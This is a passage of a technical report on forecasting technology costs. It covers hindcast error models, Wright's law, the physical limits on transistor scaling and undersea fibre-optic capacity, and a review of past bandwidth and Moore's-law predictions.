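where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ inside the brackets covers shocks that have yet to happen, and τ²/m covers the chance that the estimated drift is wrong. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, these are 10 and 20, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend. With 37 changes, the second number falls to 2.7.

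Farmer and Lafond tested this with hindcasts of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used six years of data at a time and compared each forecast with what followed, up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, since good and bad years tend to come in runs. They therefore added a parameter θ, the part of one year's shock that carries over into the next year's change:

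variance = K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

With θ at 0.63, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but that value was chosen because it matched those errors. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which a statistical test rejected as too low. The higher value may therefore compensate for something the model lacks, such as drifts that change over time.

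Forecasts more than eleven years ahead also tended to be too optimistic, though fewer technologies had enough data to test them. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus three quarters of the rate of improvement. The fastest-improving technologies, whose trends attract the most attention, therefore need the widest error bands.

Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies probably makes extrapolation look better than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to drop. The hindcasts therefore measure how well extrapolation works for technologies that turned out to improve, and the errors for a technology chosen today could be larger.

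### A ten-year forecast for transistors

The data on transistor cost cover 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. That drift is a fall of 39% a year, since e^(−0.50) = 0.61. Over ten years the expected change in log cost is −5.0, so the central forecast is that cost falls to about 1/148 of its starting level.

To find the error band, put τ = 10, m = 37 and θ = 0.63 into the longer formula:

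- τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7
- the square brackets come to −1.26 + 2.62 × 12.7 = 32.1
- the variance is 0.24² × 32.1 / 1.40 = 1.32, so the standard deviation is 1.15

A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 2.25 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of e^2.25 (about 9.5). The cost should therefore fall by a factor of between 16 and 1,400. Even with nearly four decades of data, the two ends of the band differ by a factor of about 90.

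With a short record, the band can be too wide to be useful. For laser diodes, which are light sources used in optical links, Farmer and Lafond had 13 years of data, a drift of −0.36 and a K of 0.29. The central forecast is a 37-fold fall over ten years. K is also uncertain with so few data points, so the band has to extend 2.2 standard deviations instead of 1.96, which makes it range from no fall to a 1,400-fold fall.

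If a forecaster had applied the transistor figures to Apple's phone processors in 2013, the slow end of the 95% band would have been a 22-fold fall in the cost of a billion transistors by 2024. By Bajarin's estimates, the cost fell between five- and sixfold, about three standard deviations from the central forecast. Apple's chips may not be typical of the transistors in the database, and wafer prices are uncertain, but a miss that large almost certainly reflects a change in the trend rather than random variation around it.

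For bandwidth, Norton's transit prices for 1998 to 2010 give a drift of −0.46 a year, and the range of his yearly falls implies a K of about 0.16. Starting from $5 per Mbps in 2010, the central forecast for 2026 is a third of a cent, and the slow end of the band is 6 cents. TeleGeography's median is about 9 cents per Mbps for a 100 GigE port. This miss is smaller, and port sizes have changed since 2010, but prices again fell more slowly than forecast.

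The costs of single cables are an even noisier basis for a forecast than transit prices. The FCC's *Trans-Ocean Fiber Optic Cable Capacity* table first shows capacity for both CANTAT-3 and Columbus II in 1994. CANTAT-3 cost $600 million and could carry 60,480 circuits of 64 kilobits per second, or about $155 million per Gbps. Columbus II cost $404 million for a quarter of that capacity, or $417 million per Gbps. The drift depends only on the first and last observations, so a forecaster whose series ended in 1994 would have got very different trends depending on which cable they used.

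### Does production predict cost better than time?

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, however long that takes. If this holds, a forecaster who knows how much the industry will produce should predict costs better than one who only extends a trend over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods using the same kind of hindcasts for 51 technologies.

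Wright's law did only slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where Lafond and colleagues had few forecasts. They also gave it the true figures for future production, an advantage no real forecaster has. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

The methods nearly tied because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, and log cost changes by ω for each unit of log cumulative production, then log cost changes by a constant ωr each year, as in the generalised Moore's law. For transistors, ω was −0.849 and r was 0.582, which gives −0.494 a year, very close to the −0.498 measured directly. An unusual year of production also barely changes the cumulative total, so the total rarely departs from its trend by enough to show which law is right.

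The choice between Wright's law and a time trend matters much more when production growth changes. An ω of −0.849 means that the cost of a transistor fell 44% with each doubling of cumulative production. Historically, cumulative production grew 79% a year. If that slowed to 20%, Wright's law would imply that costs fall by 14% a year instead of 39%, while a forecast based only on time would still be 39%. Slower growth in production could therefore explain part of the slowdown in transistor costs, but only if production causes costs to fall.

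Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that growing production causes costs to fall. Falling costs can also cause production to grow, because cheaper products sell better. They cite evidence against Wright's law from research on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. They also warn that their data come from published studies of experience curves, and researchers may have been more likely to publish the curves that fit well.

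### How far the two trends are independent evidence

If chips and bandwidth improved for unrelated reasons, two exponential trends would be better evidence for a general law than one. Farmer and Lafond discuss hard drives as a similar case. Hard drive performance depends on different physics from transistor density, so its exponential progress is a separate fact. But computers need storage, so the two technologies developed closely together.

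Progress in long-distance bandwidth has come to depend more on progress in chips. The optical amplifiers and multiple wavelengths that made transatlantic cables cheaper in the 1990s did not depend much on denser chips. Modern equipment puts more data on each wavelength by varying several properties of the light. This requires a powerful chip at the receiving end to undo the distortion from the fibre. Ciena's WaveLogic 6 equipment, for example, uses a chip made on a 3 nm process. The two trends were therefore most independent when bandwidth costs were falling fastest, and today's slower progress in bandwidth relies partly on progress in chips.

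The two industries also share customers and investors. Cheap computers created demand for networks in the 1990s, and AI data centres now compete for both chips and optical equipment. Shared booms can correlate the errors in the two trends. Two equally noisy trends whose errors have a correlation of r give as much information about a common rate as 2/(1 + r) independent trends. At an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.3 independent trends.

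Selection is probably the bigger problem. People cite transistors and bandwidth because those trends lasted. Suppose 100 technologies each have an even chance of keeping up their pace through any decade. After four decades, about six will have done so every time. Those six would seem to follow a law, although each would still have only an even chance of lasting another decade. Technologies that stand out for rapid progress have also often benefited from good luck or a boom, so some slowdown is likely even if nothing fundamental changes. This may partly explain why progress was slower than both forecasts above predicted.

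Information technology does stand out in the broader data, though. Of the 53 improving technologies, the four kinds of computer and communications hardware (transistors, memory chips, hard drives and laser diodes) became cheaper by 30–44% a year. Only DNA sequencing improved faster, and none of the other 48 became cheaper by more than about 11% a year. Chance is unlikely to explain why all four are so far ahead, even if researchers collected data on them because they were improving quickly.

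But some measures of information technology have improved much more slowly. Amaya and Magee traced wireless communication back to the 1890s and found that the amount of data engineers could fit into a given slice of radio spectrum grew only about 15% a year. The speed of the best wireless links grew about 5% a year until 1979, then at a continuous rate of 51% (67% a year compounded) after engineers began dividing coverage into small cells. Someone who extended the older trend from 1979 would have expected links about five times as fast by 2009, but at the new rate they became nearly five million times as fast. The old trend had lasted 84 years, longer than either the transistor or the fibre-optic record has so far.

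## Physical limits on transistors and optical fibre

Progress in chips and cables slowed for both economic and physical reasons. Chip designers can no longer lower the voltage much when they shrink a transistor, and cable engineers can get little more data through each fibre that crosses an ocean. Both groups now rely more on adding units in parallel.

### Why shrinking saved power until about 2005

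To switch a transistor, a circuit has to charge its gate and the wire attached to it. If the circuit does this f times a second, it uses power of

power = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge that the gate and wire hold per volt) and V is the supply voltage.

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when designers shrink every dimension and the voltage by the same factor. If the factor is 0.7, each transistor takes up 0.49 times its old area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as often. Its power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was. Each transistor uses half the power in half the area, so a chip with twice as many transistors, each 43% faster,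 gets no hotter.

These gains, known as Dennard scaling, helped computing power to grow by about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, according to *Soft Machines*. But chipmakers never followed Dennard's recipe exactly. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that voltage fell by about 15% per generation instead of the required 30%. At that rate, each transistor's power falls only to 0.72 of its previous value, and power per square millimetre rises by 47% in one generation and more than triples in three. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) describes how even high-end servers had reached the limit of the power they could use by the mid-2000s. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

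Leakage kept supply voltages from falling further. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls gradually, at room temperature by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. A designer who lowers the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast, and each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold raises the current through a switched-off transistor about tenfold. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature and not on the size of the device, so shrinking the transistor does not lower it. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2006 and finds that leakage typically overtakes switching as the main use of power below about 45 nm.

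Supply voltages had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts by 2014, and simple circuits can work at about 0.2 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 1 volt to 0.2 would cut it by a factor of 25. But transistors would switch more slowly, because they barely turn on at 0.2 volts.

Chipmakers made a milder version of this trade-off by putting several processor cores on each chip. Two cores running at half the clock speed and 80% of the voltage use 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 64% of the power of one fast core, and do the same work if it splits evenly between them.

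Chip designers also stopped using all their transistors at once. If voltage and clock speed stay fixed while density doubles, each transistor uses 0.7 times the power in 0.49 times the area, so power per square millimetre rises by a factor of 1.43. Without better cooling, only 70% of the transistors can then switch at the same time, and after three such generations only 34% can. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Designers fill it with memory, most of which is idle at any moment, and with specialized circuits that do one job efficiently and then switch off.

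### What sets the pitch today

Transistors kept shrinking after Dennard scaling ended, but each reduction in size brought less improvement. Other obstacles then slowed the shrinking itself.

The gate pitch has to cover the gate, an insulating spacer on each side, and the metal contact that carries current in or out. N5's gate pitch of 51 nanometres might divide into 17 for the gate, 7 for each spacer and 20 for the contact. A shorter gate has less control over the current beneath it, so the transistor leaks more. A thinner spacer brings the gate closer to the contact, which adds capacitance and slows the circuit.

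The resistance of a transistor's contact is inversely proportional to its area, so cutting both sides of the contact by 30% doubles the resistance. Current has to pass through the contact every time the transistor switches. Below some size, designers lose more speed in the contacts than they gain from the smaller transistor.

Wires have a similar problem. If a wire becomes 30% narrower and 30% shallower, its resistance per millimetre doubles. The resistance of very thin copper rises even more, because electrons in copper travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, and in a narrower wire they keep hitting the sides. Copper also needs a lining to stop it from seeping into the insulation. A lining of 2 nanometres on each side leaves 71% of the width for copper in a 14-nanometre wire, but only 60% in a 10-nanometre wire.

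Lithography, the printing of the pattern with light, limits the pitch in a different way. The finest pitch that a lens or mirror system can print in one exposure is

minimum pitch = wavelength / (2 × NA)

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the system collects. Through the 2010s chipmakers used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. At the highest aperture in use, 1.35, the minimum pitch was 71 nanometres, so they needed several exposures for anything finer. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which gives a minimum of about 20 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33 and 12 at 0.55. N5's tightest wires have a pitch of 28.

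Extreme ultraviolet light leaves some room to print smaller features, but the machines that use it cost more than $100 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The shorter wavelength also introduces a new source of error. Each photon carries 14 times as much energy as one at the previous wavelength, so the same dose of light contains one-fourteenth as many photons. They land at random, and on a very small feature there may be too few to print a clean edge.

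The size of atoms does not yet limit transistor density. TSMC's N2 process has about 265 million transistors per square millimetre in its densest logic, as estimated from N5's density figures and the gains TSMC has stated since. Each transistor therefore has about 3,800 square nanometres, enough for some 25,000 silicon atoms on the surface. Contacts, insulation and wiring take up most of that area, so engineers now try to increase density by arranging these parts differently.

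### Nanosheets, backside power and stacked transistors

A nanosheet transistor carries more current than a finFET in the same chip area. A finFET's gate touches three sides of the fin, so a fin 50 nanometres tall and 6 thick has 106 nanometres of surface to carry current. The nanosheet transistor's gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, so three stacked sheets, each 20 nanometres wide and 5 thick, have 150 nanometres. They fit in roughly the space that one fin and its gaps need. Designers can use the extra current to make the rows of circuits shorter. The gate also controls the channel better, so it can be a little shorter before leakage becomes a problem.

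Moving the power lines to the back of the chip also saves space in a row. Chips have traditionally had all their wiring above the transistors, where thick power lines take up room that thin signal wires could use. To make a chip with backside power, such as one built on Intel's 18A, the manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, turns the wafer over, grinds away nearly all of the silicon and adds the power lines from behind. N5's rows are 210 nanometres high. If removing the power lines let designers shorten such a row by 28 nanometres, the pitch of one wire, density would rise by 15%. The power lines can also be thicker on the back, so less voltage is lost on the way to the transistors.

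A larger gain should come from stacking the transistors themselves. Logic gates use two types of transistor, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low, and today these lie side by side. In a complementary FET (CFET), one sits on top of the other. Soft Machines says this essentially doubles the density. The real gain will probably be smaller, because the lower transistor needs its own contacts, which have to be routed past the upper one.

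None of the three methods requires finer lines, but each, like moving the power lines to the back of the chip, can give its main benefit only once.

### Heat and the remaining room

Stacking puts more heat under the same surface. Nvidia rates its H100 processor at up to 700 watts, most of it from a chip of 814 square millimetres, so each square millimetre already gives off somewhat less than a watt. Doubling the number of active gates per square millimetre doubles this figure unless each gate uses less power, which is hard to achieve without lower voltages. Backside power also makes cooling harder, because the manufacturer grinds away silicon that would otherwise spread heat sideways from hot spots.

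Separate tiers of circuits are worse still if the cooler touches only one side of the stack. Heat from the farthest tier has to cross all the others. If each of n tiers produces the same heat q, and each layer on the way to the cooler has the same thermal resistance R, the layer next to the cooler carries nq, the one behind it (n − 1)q, and so on. The farthest tier is then hotter than the cooler by

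qR × n(n + 1)/2

Two stacked tiers of transistors have three times the temperature rise of one, and four have ten times. Hotter transistors also leak more current, which adds heat. Memory is easier to stack because little of it is active at any moment, which is one reason manufacturers stacked memory long before logic.

According to Soft Machines, the 2023 edition of the industry's roadmap projects one more refinement of nanosheets, then CFETs, and no further shrinking after that. If the refinement adds 20% to logic density, as N2 did, and CFETs double it, density will rise 2.4-fold, to over 600 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about one and a quarter doublings, or seven to eight years of progress at the recent pace of six years per doubling.

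Kevin Zhang of TSMC, however, sees no slowdown, and Kurzweil expects three-dimensional circuits to take over. The best precedent for Kurzweil's view is flash memory, which has hundreds of stacked layers. But manufacturers can etch holes through a whole stack of flash layers at once, which spreads the most expensive steps over many layers, whereas each tier of logic needs its own finely printed pattern. The transistors in each added tier also have to form at temperatures low enough not to damage the wiring underneath, unless the manufacturer makes the tiers separately and bonds them. To keep density doubling, the number of tiers would have to double each time, from two to four to eight.

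Transistors have more room for improvement in energy use than in area. Soft Machines notes that today's logic uses several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Getting much closer to it would probably take a different kind of device, and Soft Machines suggests that the success of silicon transistors may have crowded out work on alternatives.

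### Shannon's formula and the JUNO cable

The limit for a fibre has an exact formula. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data without errors. Light in a fibre can vibrate in two directions at right angles, called polarisations, and each can carry its own signal. The maximum is then

C = 2B log₂(1 + SNR)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the spectrum in hertz and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers call this maximum the Shannon limit.

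JUNO, a 10,000 km cable between Japan and the United States, shows what it means in practice. JUNO can carry 360 terabits per second (Tbps) over 20 fibre pairs, according to Ribbon Communications' *Maximizing Subsea Capacity with Programmable 140Gbaud Transmission* (2026), or 18 Tbps per pair. Computer Weekly gives 350 Tbps, which hardly changes the result. Undersea amplifiers cover about 4.55 terahertz (THz) of spectrum, as Mark Tinka, a network engineer, notes in a presentation (Tinka, in *Spatial Division Multiplexing*). Rounding this to 4.5 THz gives

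18 = 2 × 4.5 × log₂(1 + SNR)

so the logarithm is 2 and the SNR is 3. This is an effective value, the one that perfect equipment would need. Real equipment falls a little short of Shannon's limit, so the light that arrives must be somewhat cleaner than that.

Doubling JUNO's capacity through signal quality alone would require raising the logarithm to 4 and the SNR to 15, five times as high. Doubling it again would take an SNR of 255. Every doubling of capacity squares 1 + SNR, so the first improvements to a poor signal are easy, but later ones quickly become impossible.

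Better transmitters cannot get round this. In a November 2025 trial on JUNO, the transmitter maker Ribbon sent 20 Tbps over a fibre pair, 11% more than the design figure. Ribbon acknowledges that current transmitters already work at the edge of the Shannon limit. Faster ones put more data on each wavelength but take up proportionally more spectrum, so the fibre as a whole carries no more. Ciena says its latest generation carries about 15% more data per hertz and uses 50% less power and space. It expects future generations to save money, space and energy more than they add capacity.

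### Why a brighter laser stops helping

The obvious way to raise the SNR is to send more light. Most of the noise comes from the optical amplifiers, which add random light each time they boost the signal. A longer cable needs more amplifiers, so it has more noise. Japanese researchers have sent 402 Tbps down a single fibre, but over only 50 km and using 37.6 THz of spectrum. By Shannon's formula, this implies an SNR of about 40, compared with JUNO's 3.

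However, strong light distorts itself, because the speed of light in glass depends slightly on the light's brightness (the Kerr effect). When many wavelengths share a fibre, changes in the brightness of each one alter the speed of the others. The effect is tiny, but it builds up over thousands of kilometres. A receiver tuned to one wavelength does not detect the signals on the others, so it cannot distinguish the disturbance they cause from noise.

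In 2001 two physicists at Bell Laboratories worked out how this changes Shannon's result (Mitra and Stark, in *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications*). At moderate power their formula reduces to

SNR ≈ I / (N + I³/I₀²)

where I is the signal power, N is the amplifier noise, and I₀ is a constant of the system, 32 milliwatts in their example. Doubling the signal power doubles the signal but multiplies the distortion by eight. The SNR peaks when I³ = N I₀²/2, at which point the distortion is half as strong as the amplifier noise.

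Suppose an operator at this peak doubles the laser power. If the amplifier noise is 1 unit, total noise rises from 1.5 to 1 + 4 = 5 units. The signal doubles, but the noise increases by a factor of 3.3, so the SNR falls by 40%.

Fibre can exceed this peak, because a computer with access to all the signals could calculate the distortion and remove much of it. Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015), in *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands*, accept that experiments have exceeded the Kerr limit. But they find another bound slightly higher, at around 1,000 Tbps for a standard fibre, beyond which extra power adds almost no capacity. This bound is set by how much light the glass can handle and by the quality of the transmitters and receivers.

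Newer ocean cables operate well below the peak because they don't have enough electricity to reach it. Their designers get more from the available power by spreading it over more fibres.

### Three ways to add capacity, and the power they share

Engineers can increase capacity despite the Shannon limit by adding fibre pairs, using a wider band of the spectrum, or putting several cores in each fibre. An ordinary fibre has one core, the thin central strand that guides the light.

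Most of the growth in cable capacity so far has come from adding fibre pairs. The figures below for the first four transatlantic cables come from Tinka, and those for the planned Petal cable come from *Inside Petal*, by Meta engineers Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell (2026).

| Cable | In service | Fibre pairs | Tbps per pair | Total Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 2003 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
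| MAREA | 2018 | 8 | 26 | 210 |
| Dunant | 2021 | 12 | 25 | about 300 |
| Anjana | 2024 | 24 | 21 | 504 |
| Petal | 2029 (planned) | 24, two cores per fibre | 42 (21 per pair of cores) | 1,000 |

Since MAREA, the capacity of each pair of cores has fallen by a fifth while the number of pairs has risen sixfold. Total capacity per cable grows 15% a year from MAREA to Petal, compared with about 78% a year from TAT-8 to TAT-14. International demand for bandwidth grew faster than 15%, by 29% in 2024, so operators also need more cables.

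Meta's engineers list three ways they could have doubled Anjana's capacity: 48 ordinary pairs, 24 pairs with a second band of wavelengths called the L-band, or 24 pairs of two-core fibre. They chose two-core fibre. Google's engineers had earlier explained that more fibres make a cable thicker and heavier, so it is harder to lay and repair, and it takes much longer to manufacture and test (Quigley and Cantono (2023), in *Delivering Multi-Core Fiber Technology in Subsea Cables*). Putting two cores in one strand avoids much of this. The technology is very new at sea. Its first commercial use is in Google's Taiwan–Philippines–US cable, where only the four pairs between Taiwan and the Philippines use it, according to the Daily Tribune's *Country among biggest gainer from NEC cable bid* (2026).

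All three methods run into the same shortage of electricity. Cho, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Supply-Power-Constrained Cable Capacity Maximization Using Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, give the capacity of a whole cable. Leaving out a factor for imperfect equipment, it is

C = 2MB log₂(1 + P / (2MBN₀))

where M is the number of fibres or cores, B the spectrum in each, P the total power of the signals and N₀ the noise per hertz. M and B appear only as a product. Doubling the fibres, the cores or the spectrum therefore has the same effect, and each halves the SNR unless the cable gets more power.

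At JUNO's SNR of 3, each fibre in a cable carries 2 bits per second for each hertz and polarisation. Doubling the number of fibres without adding signal power would halve the SNR to 1.5. Each fibre would then carry log₂(2.5) = 1.32 bits, so the cable's total capacity would rise by 32%. Even an unlimited number of fibres would raise capacity only 2.2-fold. Starting from an SNR of 15, the first doubling would have added 54%. Spreading the same power over more fibres adds the most capacity when the SNR is high, and cable designers have already used up much of that gain.

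### Why undersea cables have about 24 pairs

An undersea cable carries its own electricity in a copper conductor, fed from the shore at each end. The conductor has resistance, so part of the voltage is lost on the way. The amplifiers receive the most power when exactly half the voltage is lost, and that maximum is

P = V² / (4Lρ)

where V is the total voltage, L the length and ρ the resistance per kilometre. Perin, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Amplifier Physics in Maximizing the Capacity of Submarine Links*, take a cable of 14,350 km with 12,000 volts and one ohm per kilometre. The result is 2,500 watts, about as much as an electric kettle, for every amplifier between the two shores.

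With an amplifier every 50 km, each fibre needs 287 amplifiers. Twenty pairs contain 40 fibres, which need 11,480 amplifiers in total, so each amplifier gets 0.22 watts. Perhaps 0.1 watts of this goes to the control circuits and to starting the pump laser, before any amplification. Conversion losses take most of the rest. *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018) estimates that, in a cable with eight pairs, only about 2% of the electricity fed in becomes useful light.

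Capacity peaks at a finite number of fibres because each amplifier has a fixed overhead of 0.1 watts. Perin and colleagues find that the peak is at 20 pairs, or at only 8 if the overhead is 0.3 watts. The peak is very flat. With 10 pairs, their cable would carry about 80% of the 383 Tbps that it carries with 20.

Halving a cable's length doubles the available power and halves the number of amplifiers on each fibre, so each amplifier gets four times as much power. On the same assumptions, Petal's 7,000 km route would have about 5,100 watts for the 13,440 amplifiers its 96 cores would need, or 0.38 watts each. That is more than each amplifier gets on the 20-pair cable at twice the distance, which helps explain why the first cable of 1,000 Tbps will cross the Atlantic rather than the Pacific.

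The usual figure of 24 fibre pairs therefore reflects a stage of engineering rather than a fixed physical limit. Miller (2025), in *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026*, reports that undersea cables are limited to roughly 24 pairs because sending electricity across an ocean is so difficult. The Japanese manufacturer NEC qualified its first 24-pair cable and amplifiers in 2021, up from 16 pairs (Converge Digest, *NEC qualifies subsea repeaters and cables for 24 fiber pairs*, 2021). Tinka notes that by 2024 the industry was working on 32 to 40 pairs. Cho and colleagues put the best number for a typical cable at roughly 25 to 50, and say it depends more on cost than on power.

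Engineers can also waste less electricity. Amplifiers boost some wavelengths more than others, and undersea systems even this out with filters that block part of the strongest light. Cho and colleagues removed the filters from a 744 km test link and adjusted the transmitted wavelengths to compensate, which gave 19% more capacity per watt. They expect a larger gain on longer links. The saving is worthwhile but smaller than one year's growth in demand.

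On land, amplifiers can draw power from the local grid along the route. Miller reports that a conduit can hold thousands of fibre pairs. An operator who needs more capacity can light another pair. The Shannon limit still applies to each fibre, but it matters less when spare fibres are already installed.

### What parallel units cost

Adding fibres lowers the cost per bit more slowly than improving each fibre did, because each added fibre needs its own amplifiers, and its own transmitters and receivers on shore. Wavelengths on the same fibre share its amplifiers. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (2013) warned that cost and power consumption would both rise in proportion to capacity if operators ran separate systems over parallel fibres.

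Fibre pairs still share some costs, mainly those of the survey, the ship and the outer cable. Suppose these come to $200 million and each fibre pair adds $4 million. Then 24 pairs cost $12.3 million each, 48 cost $8.2 million and 96 cost $6.1 million. The first doubling saves 34% per pair and the next saves 26%, and the cost per pair cannot fall below $4 million. Each doubling of every fibre's capacity with better transmitters would have cut the cost per bit nearly in half, as long as the new transmitters cost little more than the old.

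Those savings also assume that each new pair carries as much as the old ones. If the power supply stays the same and the SNR starts at 3, going from 24 pairs to 48 raises both the capacity and the cost of this imaginary cable by 32%. The cost rises from $296 million to $392 million, and the cost per bit stays the same. Designers avoid this by improving the power supply and the amplifiers along with the fibre count.

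Cable operators have so far managed to lower unit costs, but the way they do it has changed. Brodsky (2026), in *Building Tomorrow's Internet*, lists lower unit costs as one reason why operators replace older cables with new ones of very high capacity. Near the Shannon limit, new equipment on shore adds little capacity to an existing cable, so anyone who wants much more has to pay for another cable. Operators plan to bring more than $16 billion worth of new cables into service between 2026 and 2029.

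Chips have gone through a similar change. While Dennard scaling lasted, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and reduced its power use. Designers now get more computing by adding cores, dies in a package and, before long, tiers of transistors. Soft Machines calls the gains from buying more chips fundamentally linear, and the gains from adding tiers are linear too. If a second tier costs as much to make as the first, density doubles, but the cost per transistor falls only by the saving on the wafer and the package. Manufacturers may well learn to make each tier or fibre more cheaply, but that would take a separate improvement.

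Parallel fibres scale better than parallel processors. Traffic between two continents consists of many separate messages, so twice as many fibres at full power carry twice as much traffic. A computation, however, may contain steps that have to wait for one another. If 5% of a program cannot be split between cores, adding cores cannot make it run more than 20 times as fast as it would on one.

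## Past forecasts and current roadmaps

Several well-known forecasts about bandwidth and chips are now old enough to check. The most prominent bandwidth forecasters of the 1990s expected far too much growth. With chips, the more common mistake was to predict that progress would end sooner than it did, although some forecasters who named a specific obstacle were right.

### Bandwidth forecasts of the 1990s

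In April 1997 the technology writer George Gilder predicted that the total bandwidth of communications systems would triple every year for 25 years, which is growth by a factor of 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. Galbi, who quotes the forecast, gives the capacity of US cables across the Atlantic and Pacific in 1997 as 36 Gbps. At Gilder's rate, that capacity would have reached 30 billion Tbps by 2022, or nearly 4 Tbps for every person alive. Providing it would have taken 100 million cables like Dunant, which opened in 2021 and carries about 300 Tbps.

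Dunant carries about 13,000 times as much data as Gemini, a transatlantic cable from 1997. Capacity per cable therefore grew 48% a year over 24 years. At Gilder's rate, it would have grown by a factor of 280 billion. There are more cables now, but even a hundredfold increase in their number would leave his forecast more than 200,000 times too high.

For the first three years, though, Gilder looked right. Capacity across the two oceans grew 24-fold between 1997 and 2000, and he had forecast 27-fold. Anyone checking in 2000 would have had good reason to trust his forecast for the next 22 years. But companies were building far more capacity than they could sell. Between 2003 and 2015 they laid hardly any new transatlantic cables and added capacity mainly by upgrading existing ones. Capacity on land grew much more slowly even during the boom. The bandwidth regional telephone companies sold between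 their offices grew 46% a year from 1997 to 1999.

Jack Rickard, a trade-journal editor known for debunking hype, predicted in 1996 that bandwidth everywhere would grow at least tenfold every two years. By 2000 he expected 5 Gbps on the American internet backbone and 2.88 Mbps in the home, exactly 100 times the 28.8 kbps of a good 1996 modem. In 2000 most American homes that were online still used dial-up modems, which reached 56 kbps at best. Rickard's backbone forecast was much better, since the manufacturer Nortel had shipped more than 1,500 systems of 10 Gbps by October 1998. A carrier could upgrade a few main routes quickly, but faster home connections required new equipment on millions of separate lines.

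Both men wrote just after a period of very rapid growth. Internet backbone traffic grew about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, then 100% a year in 1997 and 1998. Even in 1998, internet bandwidth was about 2% of the regional companies' inter-office bandwidth, so the internet, the fastest-growing part of the network, had little effect on total bandwidth.

Andy Grove of Intel forecast in 1994 that the cost of bandwidth would fall even faster than the cost of computing. He was right about equipment, for which Lucent estimated a 100-fold gain in optical performance per dollar over ten years, compared with 60-fold for microprocessors. The prices customers paid did not follow his forecast for several years. American computer prices fell 28% a year from 1995 to 1998, while the price of a 45 Mbps long-distance line fell about 5% a year.

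Bill Gates said in 1994 that we would have "infinite bandwidth in a decade's time". On a generous reading, he meant that bandwidth would become too cheap to ration. If Norton's transit prices fell at a steady rate from 1998 to 2010, bandwidth cost roughly $77 per Mbps per month in 2004, which was high enough that buyers still had to ration it.

### Predictions that Moore's law was about to end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law so often that the industry has long joked about it. IRDS's *Perspectives* (2023) lists "The End of the MOS Silicon Gate", from 1997, among four crises in the industry's history. Anyone who concluded around 2000 that transistor density was about to stall was wrong, because it rose nearly 700-fold between the Pentium 4 in 2000 and Apple's A14 in 2020.

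The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a forecast that engineers from many companies write together. An earlier roadmap, the ITRS, coordinated the industry's plans until 2015, and its end led to "years of disjointed efforts", according to *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2024).

An early IRDS white paper made a more specific prediction. Design-Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports that the white paper forecast that chipmakers would keep cutting costs by shrinking the gate pitch, metal pitch and row height together until about 2024, when there would be no room left for the contacts. This was a good forecast. TSMC reduced its gate pitch from 51 nanometres on N5 to 45 on N3, but Intel's 18A, which followed in 2025, has a gate pitch of 50, according to Tom's Hardware. The cost per transistor has also nearly stopped falling.

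The white paper gave a minimum gate pitch of 24 nanometres, about half the smallest pitch chipmakers have reached. That figure may be half the pitch, because the paper also gave a 12-nanometre gate and an 11-nanometre contact, which would leave only 1 nanometre of a 24-nanometre pitch for two insulating spacers. If so, the predicted full pitch was 48 nanometres, very close to the current one.

### How well the industry roadmap did

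The roadmap's record is mixed. Extreme ultraviolet lithography had been on industry roadmaps since 2001, according to IRDS's *Lithography* (2020), but manufacturers brought it into volume production only shortly before that edition. In the meantime, they kept shrinking transistors with longer-wavelength light.

The 2020 edition gave a gate pitch for each new node. The chips that followed allow a comparison:

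| Year | Gate pitch in the 2020 roadmap (nm) | Gate pitch on chips (nm) |
|---|---|---|
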